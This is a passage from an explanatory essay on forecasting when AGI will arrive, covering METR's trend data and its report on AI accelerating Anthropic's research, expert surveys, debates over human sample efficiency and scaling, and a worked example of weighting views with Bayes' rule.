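where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the early growth rate and $t_0$ is the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Early data determine $k$ and the product $Le^{-kt_0}$, but not $L$. They fit a low ceiling that is close in time as well as a high one that is further off. This is why METR doesn't fit such a curve, since small changes in the data would give wildly different ceilings.

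A forecaster therefore has to look at the causes of the trend. Growth has probably been faster since 2024 partly because companies rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of training. They can't keep multiplying that spending at the same rate once it takes up most of the budget. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain like that between two GPT generations. If Ord is right and no other source of growth replaces reinforcement learning, the trend should slow.

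AI might instead speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published a report in November 2026, which The Indian Express summarises in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

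METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

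The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. METR made a weaker claim, that it saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

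### What experts expect

Experts can weigh all this informally in surveys, but their answers depend heavily on the question. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records, published a new round in June 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects predictions from anyone.

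| Survey | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
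| Metaculus, July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters | One system passes a Turing test, does well on set language and mathematics tests, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters | One system passes a harder Turing test and exams in many subjects, writes programs, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |

The two answers from AI Impacts are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the 69 years between the answers, because respondents were told in both questions to ignore it and consider only what would be feasible. The researchers probably imagined different things when they read "task" and "occupation". Their answers also change quickly. A year earlier, the medians for the same questions were 2060 and 2164.

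The Forecasting Research Institute's dates also need careful reading, because they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Its median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of that probability falls before 2050, so the overall chance by then is about 40%. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

None of these questions covers how AGI would be developed. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked about the scaling claim in a survey it published in 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that many researchers reject the scaling claim, at least for the methods of early 2025. It is weak evidence of when they expect AGI, because someone who thinks a new method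 is necessary may expect that method next year or next century.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data gap

Almost nobody disputes that models train on far more text than a person ever hears or reads, and some forecasters rely on this fact. Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses a far better learning algorithm than any that engineers know. He guesses that human-level AGI will need only about "one consumer gaming GPU" (a single graphics card), even for training. He bases this guess mainly on an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and less on how efficiently it learns. A card that performs $10^{14}$ FLOP/s does about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in a year, roughly a six-thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If he is right, the hardware is already cheap enough, and AGI could follow soon after someone finds the algorithm.

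Yarrow Bouchard, an online essayist, infers a long delay, and in late 2025 put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Bouchard compares how fast people and DeepMind's AlphaStar learn the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019 after imitating human games and then playing the equivalent of some 60,000 years against itself. A professional who spent two-thirds of every day on the game until the age of 35 would have played for 23 years, so people learn it more than 2,500 times as fast. Another estimate of AlphaStar's practice is 13,300 years, which reduces the ratio to about 580. Opponents also change their strategies, and Bouchard expects that a person who played AlphaStar a hundred times over a month would learn how to beat it, while AlphaStar would learn nothing.

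The example illustrates well why continual learning matters, but Bouchard's probability is too low for the evidence. If, to use invented numbers, there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and a 20% chance of AGI by 2032 in that case, the overall chance is at least one in 500. Bouchard also relied on the claim that no language model had ever produced a correct and original idea in any academic field, but the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 is strong evidence against that.

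Byrnes has pointed out that his view is compatible with Bouchard's, since they both think an important ingredient is missing. They disagree about when someone will find it, and the data gap gives no evidence about the timing.

Patel accepts the gap too, but expects companies to automate a good deal of office work anyway by training models on common tasks beforehand. His December 2025 essay describes a limit on this strategy. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily learn that. Patel replies that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and has other small tasks, and that a human worker is valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task. He therefore expected AGI, which he defined as the ability to automate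 95% of knowledge work, to take another decade or two.

A commenter on Patel's essay argued that many copies could make up for slow learning. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but 10,000 copies work at the same time and pool what they learn, together they learn

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000} = 10$$

times as fast as one person. They would learn a job that takes a person a year in about five weeks. The same commenter noted that this fails for winning a war, because nobody can send the copies into thousands of different wars. Human sample efficiency therefore matters most for work that is rare, local or quick to change, and much less for work that thousands of people do in nearly the same way.

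### The sceptics of scaling

Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton all doubt that larger language models will be enough, for different reasons. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the mind works in more than one way. R&D World quotes him as saying that learning to predict sequences from large amounts of data "is just one of the things the mind does". He favours systems that combine specialised parts. LeCun thinks machines need world models to plan with. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote to Marcus praising his long campaign against overconfidence in language models.

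Someone could accept the argument of Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" and, without contradiction, prefer a machine that learns from its own experience to a language model. The essay argued that general methods that use more computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and language models learn largely by imitating human text. R&D World, however, describes Sutton's letter as a reversal of the essay's position.

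Marcus's point about the mind is a strong objection to the pattern-extraction view, but it doesn't refute the scaling claim, because a machine could use one method where people use several. He also argued in October 2025 that the gains from scaling were running out, citing disappointing models such as Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The Epoch index has kept rising at about the same rate since then. This is evidence against a general slowdown, though companies have also changed their training methods.

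### Whether AI can find what is missing

The laboratories' main answer to the sceptics is that AI can do the missing research. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes the plan as automating research first and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

In his December 2025 essay, Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. He also argued that AI companies wouldn't pay so much to teach models spreadsheets and slide presentations if they expected models to learn on the job soon. This second argument is weaker than it seems, because a company can sell a model with those skills while it waits for a better one.

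The commenter replied that existing models don't need to discover the algorithm themselves, only to speed up the people looking for it. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, the commenter suggested, then in a few years 5 to 15 years of work would remain, and faster research could cut that to one to three.

How much time AI can save depends on which parts of the research it speeds up. If the work would take $T$ years, and AI makes a fraction $f$ of it $s$ times faster, the new time is

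$$T\left[(1 - f) + \frac{f}{s}\right].$$

If AI can't help with half the work, ten years of work will still take at least five, however fast the other half becomes. The commenter's fivefold reduction requires AI to speed up more than 80% of the work.

METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests a twofold acceleration overall, which would cut ten years to five. But that figure is for well-specified tasks, and the search for a new way of learning is far from well specified. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. METR's staff rejected every test that models designed for them. The laboratories therefore have good evidence that AI speeds up much of the engineering, but little so far that it speeds up choosing what to try.

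### Combining the views in one forecast

A forecaster who is unsure which view is right can give each one a weight. The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| View | Weight | Chance of AGI by a set year if the view is true |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling: present methods are enough | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| New algorithm: machines need a better way to learn | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Long delay: machines need several advances that nobody can yet foresee | 0.2 | 0.05 |

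The overall chance is the weighted average:

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.40.$$

Now suppose that an argument about the mind persuades the forecaster to move 0.2 of the weight from scaling to long delay:

$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.29.$$

The forecast changes by the weight moved times the difference between the two chances, $0.2 \times (0.6 - 0.05) = 0.11$. Moving the same weight from scaling to new algorithm would lower the forecast by only 0.06. If the laboratories are right that AI will speed up the search, the chance under the new-algorithm view might be 0.5, and that move would lower the forecast by only 0.02. A forecaster who believes the laboratories can therefore be wrong about whether present methods are enough without being far wrong about the date.

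In practice the weights and the chances are both guesses, which can be easy to miss when the total is precise. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guesses make two forecasts differ, and whether people who both say 40% reached that figure from different guesses.

### Whether a machine has to think like a person

A common reply to any argument about AI based on the human mind is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. This is right about what is possible, since a machine can write grammatical English without learning grammar as a child does.

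The comparison with flight is less helpful for forecasts. Flight was a single achievement that anyone could recognise, whereas AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks. That is closer to building one machine that can do nearly everything birds do in the air. Aeroplanes can fly faster than any bird and carry far more, but an airliner can't land on a branch or catch an insect.

The Wright brothers could do without a theory of how birds fly because they had measurements of lift and were developing a theory of wings. A forecaster might similarly do without a theory of human thinking if engineers had a good theory of what limits machine learning. Scaling laws are part of such a theory, but they predict a model's error in predicting the next token, not its ability to learn a trade.

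Past performance is enough to forecast abilities that are similar to those already measured and only slightly more advanced. If companies keep investing and the tests stay sound, forecasters can predict how well models will do next year on software tasks that take a few hours without drawing on cognitive science. The same is true of jobs made up of such tasks.

A forecast depends on a theory of human thinking when it uses a number taken from the brain, as the biological anchors did. It needs some theory, of people or of machines, when the target includes abilities that the record barely covers, such as learning a job over several years or deciding which problem to work on. People are the only known example of a system with all the target abilities, so a theory of how they do it is a natural guide to what machines lack, though engineers may find another way to do the same things.

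Someone whose definition of AGI requires a human-like process of failure and revision also needs a theory of that process before giving any date.

### What each view predicts

The views differ in what they lead us to expect over the next few years.

| View | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | Agents catch up on messy work, and first-day scores on unfamiliar tests rise | Spending keeps growing for years but neither improves |
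| A cheap new algorithm is missing (Byrnes) | Models go on needing special training, until a new kind of system learns from a person's share of data on little hardware | Enlarged versions of existing models learn new jobs that efficiently |
| AGI is far off (Bouchard) | Models fail when conditions change, and investors lose confidence | Models adapt quickly to new conditions in many fields before 2033 |
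| Much work needs no human-like learning (Patel) | AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, while many jobs still depend on people | Models trained beforehand take over nearly all office work, or revenue stalls |
| AI will find what is missing (the laboratories) | New methods appear faster, and researchers adopt directions that AI proposed | Engineering speeds up but the discovery of new methods doesn't |

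LeCun's view also implies that systems which plan with world models should overtake language models, first in robotics. Marcus's view implies that systems made of specialised parts should do better than single large networks on unfamiliar problems.

Several of these predictions will be hard to tell apart for a while, because Byrnes, Bouchard and Patel all expect models to keep needing a great deal of training for each new skill. A better test would be to place an agent in an ordinary job for six months, let it keep whatever it learns, and compare its progress with a new employee's. The company that built the agent must not train it for that job.

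Suppose no agent passes such a test by the end of 2028, and that outcome had a probability of 0.2 under the invented scaling view above, 0.6 under the new-algorithm view and 0.9 under the long-delay view. By Bayes' rule, the weights on the three views would change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39, and the forecast would fall from 0.40 to 0.27. The forecast should probably fall further, because less time would remain before the set year under every view.
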